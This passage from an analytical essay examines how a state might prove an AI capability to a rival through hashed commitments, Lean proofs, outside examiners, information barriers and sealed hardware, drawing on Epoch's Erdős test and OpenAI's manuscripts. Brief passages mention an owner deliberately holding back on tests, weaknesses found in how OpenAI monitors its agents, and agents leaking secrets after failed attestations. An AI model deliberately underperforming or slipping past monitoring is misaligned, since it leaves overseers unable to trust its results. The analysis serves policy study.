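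Hashes can also keep the draw fair. Each side picks a secret number and publishes its hash. Both then reveal their numbers, and the sum determines which problems are drawn. Neither side can steer the result, because each fixed its number before seeing the other's.

Checking is harder when the answer is a mathematical proof, which may take experts months to read. Mathematicians can avoid this delay by writing the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A dishonest owner might still submit a proof of a slightly different statement, or a proof that assumes its conclusion. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe using a checker designed to withstand cheating. It accepts only a proof of the exact statement in a trusted copy, and rejects any proof that uses an assumption not on a short approved list.

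Only the Lean code should count in such a test, because an accompanying explanation may not match it. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found such a mismatch in OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, but not in the way the accompanying paper describes.

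### How many problems to set

Suppose the owner's system solves 16 of 20 problems. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from roughly 56 to 94 per cent. A system at the bottom of that range would do this well only one time in 40, and a system at the top would do this badly only one time in 40. More problems narrow the range slowly:

| Problems set | Solved | 95% interval for the true rate |
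| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 16 | 56% to 94% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many problems. Each answer also gives the rival more to study or train on, and this leakage adds up over successive tests. An owner that wants to prove a rate of about 80 per cent to within 4 points has to reveal 20 times as many answers as one that stops at 20 problems.

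The rival may not need to know the rate that precisely. If a state without the capability would solve 30 per cent of the problems, it would get 16 or more out of 20 right less than once in 100,000 tests, and 5 out of 5 right about once in 400. The owner should therefore propose problems that a weaker system would almost never solve, so that a few answers are enough.

Both sides must also count every test. A system that solves half the problems on average would get at least 16 out of 20 about once in 170 tests, so an owner that could quietly discard tests with poor scores might eventually have a high score to show.

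### Epoch AI's test on 68 open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solutions would each merit a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, no internet access and no human help. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other models solved none.

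The test was meant to answer objections from the mathematician Terence Tao, who had said that companies announced their AI successes but not their failures, and often didn't disclose the cost or how much people had helped. Epoch set the problems in advance, reported every attempt and required Lean proofs. An outsider can conclude that Astra could solve at least two problems that nobody was known to have solved, for less than $300 each and without human guidance.

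The outsider can't conclude much about Astra's success rate on other hard problems. Two out of 68 gives an interval of about 0.4 to 10 per cent, and that treats the problems as a random sample even though Bloom chose them by hand. Making 100 attempts at one problem would reveal little about the next, because some of these problems are evidently easy for Astra and most are out of its reach. Across the original run and Epoch's further, less systematic attempts, Astra solved one of the two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four. It also solved three more at least once, but 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems all failed.

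Epoch also had trouble enforcing its own budget. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch used an older model's, which were about half as high. The attempts therefore ran with nearly twice the intended budget. Epoch corrected the results afterwards and excluded a solution that cost $405. Two hostile governments would find it much harder to agree on such a correction.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

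On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI published the results it considered significant enough.

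About 42 per cent of the main results in OpenAI's manuscripts came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). People have to check the rest. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one had a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

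Even with these errors, the release is strong evidence that OpenAI has a system that can solve many open problems. OpenAI chose what to publish, but this matters less than it would in an exam, because a company without such a system would have had to find all those new proofs some other way. Faking the result would be about as hard as achieving it. The Lean proofs are especially good evidence, because a foreign government could check them without trusting OpenAI, as long as its own experts confirmed that the formal statements correctly express the problems.

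The release doesn't show how reliable the system is. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9 per cent, but this isn't a dependable success rate, because a family of results isn't the same as a solved problem, OpenAI left out lesser results, and some of the unverified proofs may be wrong. Several mathematicians also suspected that the model had posed some of the problems itself, and OpenAI did not respond to a question about this. A model may do much worse on problems set by a rival than on problems it chose itself.

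Outsiders also can't confirm how the system produced the proofs. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, but it didn't publish the prompts or how much computing it used on each problem. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and replicate the results.

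Hashes would have made OpenAI's earlier claims easier to check. On 21 September, OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but it didn't list them. If it had published a hash of each proof that day, readers could have confirmed in October which proofs it already had in September.

On 26 October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. The company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of physicists examined it. A hash would have done less for this claim, because it could later show that the text hadn't changed but not that the proof was correct. Showing that would take a reader, a Lean check or a zero-knowledge proof.

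### What correct answers don't prove

The rival can't see whether people did some of the work. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians ran First Proof, a challenge that gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions with their AI models, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The rules barred mathematical help from people. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten questions, but the company said its models had also received feedback from experts. OpenAI disclosed this, but a bluffing state would not. A short deadline offers some protection. If the best experts need a day to solve a problem, a one-hour limit rules them out, however many the owner employs.

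Short deadlines do less to rule out extra computing, because many machines can try different approaches at once. OpenAI used a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing on the Navier–Stokes problem, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. In Epoch's test, Astra solved two problems in a run that cost roughly $20,000, and five after more than $220,000 of computing across all attempts. The expense doesn't matter if the owner claims only that the capability exists, but the rival has good reason to ask what the answers cost if the owner claims it can use the capability cheaply and often.

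Success in mathematics may also be weak evidence of military or research ability. Epoch warns that Erdős problems don't represent even all of mathematics, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test measures solving problems, not finding good ones, which is often the harder part of research. Scientific American reports that the key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. Combining known ideas could be very useful in weapons research, but doing so wouldn't show that a system can run experiments or plan a military campaign.

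The owner could propose a class of problems closer to the capability it claims, though these often reveal more information. To test hacking, the rival could build networks and hide flaws in them. It would learn little from having those flaws found, since it put them there, but planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. Finding real flaws would be better evidence, but the rival could then repair them. Some abilities, such as military strategy, don't suit this kind of test because nobody can quickly check whether a solution is good.

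The answers may themselves be valuable. In October, OpenAI published a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Researchers in any country can now look for faster algorithms that they had assumed were impossible. A rival that set open problems would get discoveries like this without giving anything in return, along with proofs it might use to train its own models. The owner loses less if the rival sets problems it has already solved but never published, as the First Proof mathematicians did. But apart from special cases such as factoring, the rival can then set only problems that it can solve itself.

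Even a rumour of success can help a competitor, as it helped Tartaglia. OpenAI says it put its model to work on the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions that includes Navier–Stokes, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one (Hindustan Times, *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*). Tao warned that rumours like this may lead mathematicians to stop sharing promising research directions (quoted in Willison, 2026).

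Finally, a test shows only the minimum a system can do. The owner may hold back on purpose, or the test's rules may hide part of the system's ability. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. A model that found such a proof during Epoch's test could easily have used up its budget before writing it in Lean.

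Solving hard problems can convince a rival that the owner is strong, but it can't assure the rival that the owner hasn't held back a stronger system. OpenAI began training the model behind the October manuscripts on 28 August, four days before Epoch published Astra's score of 2 out of 68. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had been solved, many of them in OpenAI's October release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). A government that had treated the September score as the limit of American ability would have been badly wrong within five weeks.

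## Using an outside examiner or escrow

A rival that sets problems for the owner's system keeps the answers. The owner can prevent this by showing the answers only to an outsider, who tells the rival whether the system passed. If the rival trusts the outsider, it learns what the system can do without seeing its work, so Arrow's first premise, that a buyer can't know what information is worth before having it, no longer holds.

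### How firms use a third party

A company that runs its payroll on a small supplier's software will need the source code, the text programmers build the program from, if the supplier goes bankrupt. The supplier doesn't want to hand over the code earlier, because the customer could then manage without the supplier. So the supplier deposits the code with an escrow agent, under a contract that lists the events that release it. For a further fee, many agents will build the program from the deposited code and confirm that it matches the one the customer uses, so the customer knows the deposit is genuine without having read it.

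Two competitors planning a merger are in a position somewhat like that of rival states. Each needs the other's prices and costs to decide what the deal is worth, but they will go on competing if it falls through. They often give the figures to outside accountants and lawyers, known as a clean team, who report only totals, such as how much the merged firm would save.

Outside examiners and escrow agents have no use for the secrets they see, and anyone they betray can sue them. They also answer narrow questions, such as whether code builds. If an escrow agent wrongly certifies that it does, any programmer can later expose the mistake. A trustworthy agent can be worth a great deal to a seller. In Hörner and Skrzypacz's model of selling information, the seller captures the information's full value only with a third party's help.

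States can ask narrow questions too, but no court could make an examiner compensate a state for losing its lead in AI, and no examiner could afford to. Few examiners are neutral between the United States and China.

Escrow has worked between hostile governments when the deposit was money. In January 1981, the United States moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Once Algeria certified that the 52 American hostages had left Iran, the Bank of England began paying out the money, most of it to settle or secure Iran's debts to banks. A rival state could similarly deposit a payment to be released once an examiner confirms that the owner has the capability it claims.

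Escrow is a poor fit for an AI system's weights, because the owner doesn't intend to hand them over and a deposit would only create another copy to steal. The owner could instead deposit a full record of the examination, which the escrow agent would open if the rival later produced evidence that the examiner's verdict was false. Or the owner could keep the record and give the rival a hash of it, so that the rival could check that the record hadn't been changed if it was later disclosed.

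### How an examination works

The two sides agree on the claim to be tested, then the examiner brings tests that the owner hasn't seen. Stephenson Harwood, a law firm, points out that AISI had been running the same hacking tests since 2023, so it could compare a new model with earlier ones. The rival could add sealed problems of its own, which the examiner would open on the day of the test.

If the model stays on the owner's machines and the examiner sends it tasks over a network, the weights are fairly safe, but the examiner can't be sure the answers come from that model. The owner could pass the tasks to a larger system or to human experts. Moving the weights to the examiner's machines removes most of that doubt but makes the weights only as safe as the examiner's security. As a compromise, the examiner could visit a guarded room on the owner's premises, leave phones outside and run the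 model on a computer with no outside connection.

Hackers already target examiners. METR (2026), an American nonprofit that tests leading models before release, disclosed two incidents in August. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used it for three weeks, consuming credits worth about $600,000. In May, hackers who may have wanted access to the most advanced models probed METR's systems and tried to deceive its staff. Around that time, METR had accidentally left some sensitive models' outputs exposed to anyone who found a particular software flaw, though it believes the attackers did not reach them. Those hackers appeared to want money. A rival government would probably be more skilled and patient, especially if the examiner held the model's weights.

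Rules about records can limit the damage. Under the rules METR (2026) described in February, only researchers working on a model's evaluation can see its outputs, and they refer to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda". METR also warns its staff about less obvious leaks, such as a meeting title on a room-booking screen or a bet on a public prediction market. Even saying that METR has no access to one model can reveal which model it does have. An examiner working between rival states could also destroy the outputs after grading them, but then nobody could recheck the grades.

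The owner will want to read the report before the rival does. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the raw reasoning traces. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could publish, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Readers have to take evidence they can't see on trust, but the examiner can tell them which conclusions depend on it. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tried to mark each point where such evidence had shaped its conclusions.

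An owner can reasonably withhold evidence that would help others copy the capability, but it shouldn't be able to suppress the examiner's verdict. Otherwise it could discard bad results. The rival should therefore know beforehand that an examination is taking place and when the examiner will announce the result.

### The verdict on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, so most people had only the company's word for its hacking skill. The AI Security Institute, which had early access, reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

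AISI published these scores without the weights or transcripts. A foreign engineer could learn from them that the feat was possible, that an attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and that the model was still improving at that limit. They also show that the model failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial site. None of this explains how to train such a model or carry out the attack.

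AISI found that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

A verdict like this can quickly go out of date. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a month later AISI tested a newer version of the model, which completed the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on the corporate attack could be luck, since two equally able models would produce a gap that large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. Completing Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, because no model had done so before.

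### Whether Beijing would believe it

A verdict changes the rival's mind less if the rival thinks the examiner would lie for the owner. Suppose Beijing initially puts the probability that the capability exists at 0.3 and expects AISI to confirm any capability that is real. If Beijing thinks AISI would endorse a false claim 5 per cent of the time, a positive verdict raises that probability to about 0.9. If it thinks AISI would do so half the time, the probability rises only to 0.46. With full belief worth 40 to the owner, as in the earlier examples, the verdict is worth about 24 in the first case and about 6 in the second. Finding a more trusted examiner could therefore help the owner more than running further tests.

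Beijing has good reasons to doubt AISI. The institute belongs to the government of a close American ally, and it works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of an intelligence agency. It also depends on American companies for early access to their models. Its post on Mythos Preview leaves out where the model ran, so a suspicious reader can't rule out that Anthropic gave the model hidden help.

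Beijing would also have reasons to believe the verdict. AISI reported the model's failure on Cooling Tower, and it addressed its advice to organisations that needed to improve their security, not to a foreign government. Beijing can also check some of AISI's other work, because AISI has run the Chinese model GLM-5.2 through the same simulated attack, and Chinese engineers could repeat the test on a similar network built from AISI's published description. If they got similar results, they would have more reason to trust AISI's skill and honesty, though AISI could still tell the truth about public models and lie about a secret one. Beijing would have more reason to suspect such a lie if Washington cited the verdict while demanding a concession.

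### Finding an examiner both sides accept

Both governments need to trust the examiner, since it could lie for the owner or leak to the rival. A country that satisfies one government may alarm the other. The Korean armistice of 1953 created a commission of neutral nations to check, among other things, that neither side brought in reinforcements. The American-led command chose Sweden and Switzerland, and the other side chose communist Poland and Czechoslovakia. The command accused the Polish and Czechoslovak inspectors of spying, and in 1956 it ended inspections in the South.

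A small state without a leading AI laboratory, such as Switzerland, has less use for what it learns as examiner. But it also has fewer experts able to run a rigorous examination, and both Washington and Beijing could pressure it. An international body would be harder for one government to control, but its staff would come from many countries, and any staff member might leak.

A joint team of experts from both sides would remove the need to find a neutral party. Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. They risked little because the models were already public. If a joint team examined a secret system, the rival's engineers would see the outputs, which is what the owner wants to prevent.

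### When inspection exposes too much

Arms control has the same difficulty. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states so rarely agree to limit weapons when an arms race costs both sides money. Fear of secret cheating is only part of the answer, because a state could let in enough inspectors to show that it wasn't cheating. But the inspectors may also learn things that would help their government in a war.

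In their model, one state could secretly arm, and another inspects it. Let *λ* be the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, *k* its cost and *G* the gain from success. Let *τ* be the chance that inspectors detect the attempt, *S* the most that the inspecting state can offer for compliance, and *δ* the value today of 1 in the next period. An agreement can deter cheating if

*δ* × (*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*.

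The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, either because inspectors catch it or because it reveals its new weapons, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose *δ* is 0.9, *G* is 100, *k* is 1 and *S* is 20. If arming has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, inspectors must detect it at least 38 per cent of the time, and if the chance is 20 per cent, at least 93 per cent of the time.

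Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. The security requirement sets a maximum, above which the inspecting state would learn so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces. If the maximum in this example were 60 per cent, the two states could reach an agreement in the slower case but not in the faster one.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors wanted to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that hid his weapons programmes. The same office protected him, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, so inspections that could show he had disarmed could also expose him to a coup. Iraq obstructed the searches even though it had suspended its programmes by 1996, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence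 that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off. That is harder to establish than the trade-off itself, particularly if Gartzke is right that whether a crisis becomes a war is close to random.

Weak states have reason to resist inspection too. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen. So if an owner refuses an examination, a rival can't tell whether the owner is protecting a strong system or hiding a weak one.

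An owner proving a capability has an easier task than Iraq had. Iraq needed to show that it had no forbidden weapons anywhere, so inspectors had to search everywhere. The owner only has to show that one system exists, and it can choose where the inspection happens. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off between verification and secrecy to be mild when inspectors could learn few other secrets along the way. An examiner who only sends tasks over a network could learn very few, but one who reads training code and interviews engineers could learn most of them.

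The trade-off becomes severe again if the rival wants proof that the owner has nothing stronger in reserve. The examiner would then have to search every data centre where the owner might be running another model, much as the inspectors in Iraq had to search the palaces.

### Hiding the measurement from the examiner

Coe and Vaynman note that a third party who reveals only whether a state has complied would, in principle, remove the trade-off. But a state may fear that the third party is biased or that spies have penetrated it. Equipment that hides the details from the inspectors reduces the danger from spies.

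The United States and the Soviet Union used this idea in the treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of nearly any missile site at any time, but then concluded that it couldn't accept them itself. Later it proposed access to a single production plant. American engineers devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted missiles made there.

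Engineers have developed similar devices, called information barriers, for inspecting nuclear warheads. An inspector who has to confirm that a container holds a real warhead could measure its radiation, but the full measurement could reveal design secrets. With a barrier, the detector sends its reading to a computer in a sealed box. The computer checks agreed conditions, such as whether the object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium, and turns on a green or red light. The inspector sees only the light. American and Russian engineers worked on such devices with the International Atomic Energy Agency from 1996 to 2002, but no treaty has yet used one to confirm a warhead.

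The host fears that the box secretly stores the measurement, while the inspector fears a hidden switch that always turns on the green light. One remedy is to build several identical boxes from simple parts. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes another home to dismantle. The host keeps the box that made the measurement, in case it has stored anything.

An AI examination could work the same way. A program would give the system 10 problems, grade the answers and display only whether it had solved at least 8, so nobody would need to see the answers. Engineers hope eventually to replace the human examiner with sealed hardware, but two governments could begin with an isolated computer and a grading program that both had read. To check for a hidden switch that forces a pass, the rival could first test a weak public model on the same equipment and see whether it failed.

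This method would also allow the owner to accept the rival's own officials as examiners, because they would learn only the result. The officials might publicly claim to be unconvinced, but that would matter little if they told their government the truth.

Even yes-or-no answers reveal more as they accumulate. Ten answers can distinguish 1,024 different scores if the rival can choose a new pass mark each time, so the two sides should fix the pass mark and the number of questions before the examination starts. An information barrier works only for tests that a program can grade, such as Lean proofs and most simulated hacking.

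### What existed in late 2026

At the leading American laboratories, the closest equivalent to an outside examiner was the embedded evaluator. Anthropic's Amodei promised in September to bring in independent evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Later that month, six American companies signed a voluntary White House document that included a pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess.

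Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic is also giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. METR accepts no payment for assessing risks but does accept free use of the companies' models.

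In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

A demonstration to a rival would need a different kind of examiner from the evaluators embedded in AI companies. Those evaluators investigate whether a company is developing AI safely, a broad question that requires broad access. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. A company benefits from learning about such weaknesses, but so would a rival's spies. Beijing is also unlikely to trust a verdict from an evaluator that Anthropic pays.

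The two governments now have a forum where they could discuss joint examinations. On 25 September, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council confirmed both the next day. Bessent said the channel is meant to warn the other side promptly of serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither announcement, as quoted, provides for either state to examine the other's systems.

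The main result on AI from the Shenzhen summit on 19 November was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Bessent announced it on American television, but that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese state news agency's milder account, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. An examiner would struggle to verify such a promise, because each state would have to show that none of its forces had left a military decision to AI alone.

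The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects could be more useful to an owner planning a demonstration. American and Chinese examiners could agree on a test, run it separately on the same open-weight model and compare scores. Neither side would reveal a secret, because both can already download the model. If the scores repeatedly matched, each government would have some evidence that the other's examiners were competent and honest before relying on them to judge a secret system.

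## Proving a capability inside sealed hardware or by cryptography

A state could avoid relying on a human examiner by running the test on a computer that hides its contents even from its operators. It could also publish its system's results with a mathematical proof that the rival can check without seeing the system. Sealed hardware adds little to the computing a test needs, but both sides have to trust the company that made the chips. Proofs don't require that trust, but they need far more computing and so far cover only simple kinds of test.

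### How sealed hardware works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor. It encrypts a program's memory so that the machine's operator and other software can't read it. The chip also holds a secret signing key from its maker. When a program starts, the chip computes the program's hash and signs it, and anyone can check the signature against the maker's published keys. The signed hash, called an attestation, lets a remote party confirm which program is running and that the chip is genuine.

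The owner and the rival could agree on a test program beforehand and each compute its hash. The sealed machine would load the owner's weights, take the rival's problems, grade the answers and display only a pass or a fail, as information barriers do for nuclear warheads.

Running a model this way slows it only slightly. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites a benchmark in which Nvidia's Hopper chips lost no more than about 7 per cent of their performance. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents similar technology as a way to protect the company's model weights and its users' data. But researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from TEEs.

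### A sale inside a sealed machine

Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI*, use TEEs to tackle Arrow's paradox directly. In their model, an inventor has an idea worth *ω* if a buyer invests in it, but only a fraction *α*<sub>0</sub> of that if she develops it alone. In an ordinary meeting, she keeps quiet for the reason Arrow gave. The sealed version works like this:

1. The inventor gives her idea to an AI agent, and the buyer gives his agent a budget.
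2. Inside the TEE, the inventor's agent shows the buyer's agent the idea.
3. The agents bargain over a price.
4. If both accept, the TEE releases the idea to the buyer and the money to the inventor. If either refuses, it erases the session.

The buyer's agent still sees the idea before the buyer pays, but the agent can't take the idea out, so a buyer who doesn't pay gets nothing.

Suppose the idea is worth 0.8 and *α*<sub>0</sub> is 0.4. The inventor could earn 0.32 alone. A deal adds 0.48, which the agents split equally, so she gets 0.56 and the buyer gets 0.24. In general, her share of the value is (1 + *α*<sub>0</sub>)/2, or 70 per cent here.

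Stephenson and colleagues argue that the scheme would keep most of its benefits even if the agents made mistakes, because the budget limits how much the buyer can overpay. That seems too optimistic, because in their model the inventor's agent rejects any offer below her share. A buyer's agent that offers too little as often as too much would therefore lose half its deals, however small its errors. If the errors are small, the buyer can avoid this by telling his agent to offer slightly more than it thinks necessary.

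If a state wants a concession but is keeping its system, the TEE would release only a yes-or-no verdict from the rival's agent and erase the session whatever the answer. The agent couldn't smuggle out the weights in an answer that short, and it could ask follow-up questions, which a fixed grading program can't. But the rival government would have to act on a one-word answer from an agent that a more capable system might have fooled.

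The TEE also can't deliver the concession. It can release a digital payment, but it can't move troops or lift export controls.

### How valuable a secret the hardware can protect

To guard against a breach, Stephenson and colleagues propose splitting the secret among several companies that run TEEs, so that it takes *k* of them working together to reconstruct it. Let *p* be the chance that someone detects a given company's breach, and let *C* be what each company loses if the plot comes to light. The scheme can protect a secret worth up to

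Φ = *kC* × (1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>) / (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

The formula compares what a colluding company can expect to gain and lose. The group escapes detection with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, and each company then gets *ω*/*k*. Otherwise, each loses *C*. Colluding doesn't pay if

(1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> × *ω*/*k* ≤ (1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>) × *C*,

which rearranges to *ω* ≤ Φ. If *p* is 0.1 and *C* is 1, Φ is about 3.5 for 5 companies and 18.7 for 10.

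The inequality printed beside the formula for Φ in *NDAI* doesn't match it. The inequality uses *p*<sup>*k*</sup> as the chance of detection, but that is the chance that someone notices all *k* breaches, when noticing one would be enough. If the inequality were right, 5 companies could protect a secret worth no more than 0.00005, and adding more companies would make the secret less safe. The formula fits the situation Stephenson and colleagues describe, so the mistake is probably in the inequality.

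They also make a rough estimate in dollars. They take *C* to be the future profit a company would lose if customers stopped trusting its TEEs, about $7.5 billion for each of five large cloud companies. If any three could reconstruct the secret, with a 4.4 per cent chance of being caught, the scheme could protect a secret worth about $1 billion. They call these assumptions somewhat ad hoc. A lead in AI that could decide a war would be worth far more than $1 billion to a state.

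### When the attacker is a state

The penalty *C* deters a company that fears losing customers, but a rival state can cancel it by promising to cover everything the company would lose. *C* then falls to zero, and so does Φ. If the state also pays a reward, or can order the company to cooperate, the company has a reason to break in even if it expects to be caught. A rival that owns the hardware can take it apart in its own laboratory, where nobody else would notice, so *p* and Φ are both zero however large the penalty is.

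Choosing companies from several countries helps only if the rival controls few of them. Suppose reconstructing the secret takes 10 companies, and the rival controls 5 that would help it for free and without risk of detection. The rival then needs only 5 more, and the limit falls from 18.7 to 3.5.

Splitting the secret also works better for storing weights than for using them. To run the model, the companies have to either combine the weights on one machine, which is then the only one the rival has to break into, or compute jointly on their separate pieces, which is very slow for a large model.

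The owner would do better to keep the sealed machine on its own premises, but then the rival must worry about a forged attestation. Attestation moves trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so Beijing could reasonably suspect that Washington had ordered one of them to sign a false statement. An American owner would have the same worry about loading its weights onto Chinese chips. The rival could buy similar chips and dismantle them to look for altered circuits, but this wouldn't show whether the maker had kept copies of the keys.

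### Whether an AI agent can tell a safe machine from an unsafe one

The scheme in *NDAI* works only if the inventor's agent shares information freely inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and guards it elsewhere. But a language model cannot directly detect what machine it is running on, so it has to rely on information in its input about its surroundings.

*Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested how 10 models respond to such information. Each model acted as an inventor's agent, and a buyer's agent asked it for full technical details of an invention. Another model scored the reply from 0 (revealed nothing) to 1 (revealed everything). Each model did five runs for every combination of 10 inventions and four conditions, for a total of 2,000 runs. The table gives the average scores.

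| What the agent was told | All 10 models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It is not in a TEE | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| It is in a TEE, with no way to check | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| It is in a TEE, and the attestation is valid | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| It is in a TEE, but the attestation fails | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44 |

All 10 models disclosed less when the attestation failed than when they couldn't check. A valid attestation made seven disclose more and three disclose less. On average, a claim of safety alone raised disclosure by 0.14, and valid evidence for it added only 0.02. Bottazzi and Park conclude that the models can reliably detect danger but not verify safety. Even after a failed attestation, GPT-5.2 still revealed nearly half the details, which would worry an owner with a valuable secret.

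The experiment used simulated attestation results and no real TEE. Bottazzi and Park also treat disclosure as a measure of how safe the agent believes it is, but an agent might hold back to get a better price, and its instructions were to balance progress towards a deal against the risk of leaks. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, they found that AI players formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate inside a supposedly sealed environment.

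An owner can have an ordinary program, rather than a language model, decide whether a machine is safe. The owner encrypts the secret, and the program releases the key only to a machine with a valid attestation. An agent on an unsafe machine would then have nothing to reveal. The owner would still need to check beforehand that its agent will disclose enough when the machine is safe.

### Agreeing to forget

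Schlegel and Sun study the erasure step by itself. They imagine a pill that makes a person forget chosen information. The person remembers taking the pill, and everyone else sees them take it. Taking it commits the person not to exploit the information, because they no longer know it.

In one of their stories, an American agent in Moscow wants to sell the KGB a list of spies. The KGB pays through an intermediary and holds the agent while it checks the names. If it rejects the list, its officers take the pill and the agent returns the money, so they gain nothing by pretending a good list is worthless. If it accepts the list, he keeps the money, and the KGB can make him take the pill so that he can't sell the names again.

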